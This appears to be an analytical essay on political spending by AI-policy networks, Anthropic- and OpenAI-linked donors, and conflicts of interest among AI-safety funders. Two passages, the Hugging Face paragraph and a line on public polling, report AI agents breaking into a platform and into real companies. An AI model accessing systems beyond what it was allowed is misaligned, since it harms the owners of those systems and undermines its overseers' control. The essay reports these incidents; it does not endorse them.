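Other outlets have also scrutinized Anthropic. Fortune (2025) traced the career of Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board and now works at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) covered Claude Corps, the company's program for placing fellows in nonprofits, and included a critic who thinks governments should study AI's effects themselves rather than leave that to the companies. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) relayed Sacks's charge that the company uses fear to get rules that suit it.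 The Washington Examiner has been harsher. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) was more sympathetic to the company and called the idea that safety is just a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for people who want faster development.

Industry has drawn more criticism partly because of what people found. Nobody has caught safety groups offering influencers $5,000 for unlabeled videos or linked them to sock puppet accounts. But the investigators who search website code and vendor registrations are mostly critics of industry, and nobody seems to have examined the safety side's vendors as closely.

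### Two small groups of rich donors

Campaign finance groups reject the argument over which side has suffered more. Campaign Legal Center treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's money as coming from one "incredibly small group" with an interest in how governments regulate AI. It argues that when such donors dominate the discussion, policy follows what they paid for and everyone else's concerns come second. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. It proposes more disclosure, stricter rules on independence from candidates and an end to unlimited spending, all of which would apply equally to both networks.

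One firm and one couple supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's money. Anthropic supplied about two-fifths of Public First Action's total of roughly $100 million. It gave $20 million of the $80 million that the group said it had raised by the end of June, and another $20 million in July.

Some insiders share the center's worry. A former Andreessen Horowitz partner wrote in a New York Times essay, *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, that AI policy needs legislators who are "informed enough, and independent enough" to turn public debate into lasting law. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, gave such critics some help. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient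 Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that philanthropy is well suited to "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but might not win a vote. That is a reasonable defense of paying for research or shrimp welfare, but a poor one of paying for election ads.

The center says little about what the donors want, which weakens its argument. Voters lose little by treating the two networks as one interest if both want nearly the same laws, but otherwise it matters which one wins.

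### How far apart the networks are

A voter couldn't have learned the answer from most of the ads. Koltai found that Public First's super PACs, like Leading the Future's, took different positions on Trump with different audiences. In Texas they promoted both Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat, in ads that didn't mention AI.

CNBC described the two networks' policy differences as "far more nuanced" than being for or against regulation, and noted that both support some safeguards and want to protect children online. The networks have also favored some of the same politicians. In April, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) and other groups urged five House Democrats to disavow Leading the Future's support. Public First Action praised one of the five, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, in an ad.

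Public First says its rival, Leading the Future, fights all regulation in private while asking for a federal standard in public, according to Transformer. Leading the Future's support for the weakened RAISE Act suggests that it doesn't oppose all regulation, but its campaign against Alex Bores shows that it resists anything much stronger. Anthropic now wants mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. The two sides are therefore far apart on possible future laws, though close on existing ones.

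### Profit and conviction

Many people trust a donor more if he has nothing to gain. A company that would lose money under a rule has a reason to oppose it whether or not the rule prevents harm, so its opposition is weak evidence against the rule. *The Closing Window* adds that AI companies select leaders who already believe in building advanced AI and who expect large personal rewards from continuing, even if the work endangers everyone else.

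Conviction can also be dangerous, because a donor who thinks humanity's survival is at stake may accept great harm to other people and has no profits or losses to help him judge when to stop. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a press report on the fellowship debate, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who thought Washington had "skipped entirely over" research into whether the risk exists. The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. One anonymous complaint can't show how common that fear is, but people have reason for it in a field with one dominant funder.

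Both motives appear on both sides. Greg Brockman has described his political giving as serving OpenAI's mission, and Anthropic sells AI. Motive is more useful for predicting the mistakes a donor is likely to make. Companies tend to exaggerate what a law costs, as Andreessen Horowitz did when it misread whom SB 1047 covered. Donors who fear catastrophe tend to exaggerate the danger, or to fund people who do.

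### Safety donors with a stake in Anthropic

Several important safety donors have owned stakes in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by 2025 his stake was reportedly worth about $500 million. The Washington Examiner reports that he transferred it to his charity that year. The transfer removed most of his personal profit motive, but the charity still has a financial interest in Anthropic because it has more to give away if the company does well.

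Anthropic's founders have a clearer financial interest. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and by Forbes's estimate, each founder's remaining 20% was worth about $1.4 billion in February. A founder who keeps the pledge in full still gains a great deal when the share price rises. By the same test, Andreessen Horowitz has a profit motive through its investment in OpenAI.

Still, Moskovitz's foundation was funding work on AI safety before Anthropic existed, according to Transformer. His later investment in the company could have strengthened his concern about AI safety or made him slow to criticize Anthropic, but it can't have caused that concern.

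The more serious problem concerns the groups meant to oversee AI companies. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, discusses what happens when a company's staff become the main funders of these groups. Such groups might go easy on Anthropic and be harder on OpenAI without anyone telling them to. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which wants to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient could have other reasons, and Berger told Smith that his organization lacks the companies' "personal stakes."

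One case from this summer shows how these interests can overlap. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in outside analysts, including the chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Coefficient had awarded Redwood about $36.6 million, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Coefficient's main funder had backed OpenAI's chief rival. But OpenAI chose the analysts itself, and two of them came from METR, which refuses money from AI companies and their executives, so there is little reason to think the connection shaped their findings.

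Policies on accepting money from AI companies and their employees vary widely. Tarbell takes no money from the leading AI developers or their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' staff. TNW also points out that if AI shares crash, there will be less money for scrutinizing AI companies.

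### Size and secrecy

Critics of Leading the Future usually focus on its spending, while those of Public First usually object to its secrecy. Both networks are large by the standards of other industries. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* compares the roughly $250 million raised by the crypto industry with the $20 million raised by real estate, the next-largest industry. Public First's super PACs have also passed $20 million, so size alone can't justify worrying about only one network.

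The experiment by Ridout and colleagues suggests that secrecy can make each dollar more effective. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging how much money is involved. They cannot verify Public First Action's claim that it raised $80 million, or find out what Build American AI has spent.

What a group hides matters too. Hiding a vendor, as with Leading the Future's ads, mostly conceals who did the work and whether anyone coordinated illegally. Hiding a donor conceals whose interest an ad serves, which voters have more reason to want to know. The influencer deals hid more, because viewers couldn't tell they were watching an ad. Public First therefore has the worse record on naming election donors, though Leading the Future's network has done more to disguise its messages.

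Transformer acknowledges that hiding a campaign donor is much less dangerous than hiding the flaws of a powerful AI model. But Public First demands openness from AI companies, so it can expect the comparison, which it could end by publishing a list of its donors.

### What a donor's name can prove

Sacks made the most ambitious argument based on funding in November 2025, when he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and traced more than $1 billion to a few effective altruist donors. He also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, saw more benefit than harm in AI.

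The map is evidence that a few donors matter a great deal to these groups, but not that the groups changed public opinion. The poll isn't evidence of that either, because China and the United States differ in far more than their exposure to safety advocates. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which aren't the donors' main concerns. The later Politico poll suggests that fear of extinction has spread too, but by then AI systems had broken into real companies and several industry leaders had called for a slowdown.

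Adelstein also pointed out that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it." The same reasoning applies to claims backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Brookings read SB 1047 and found that the firm's lawyer was right about the shutdown rule and wrong about fine-tuning. The firm's money was behind both claims, so no one could have used the funding to determine which was true.

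Funding matters more when readers can't check a claim themselves, as with a private safety test or an anonymous source. It also affects which questions people study. A foundation that fears catastrophe has little reason to pay for research showing that the danger is small, and a trade association has little reason to pay for a study showing that a safety law is cheap to obey.
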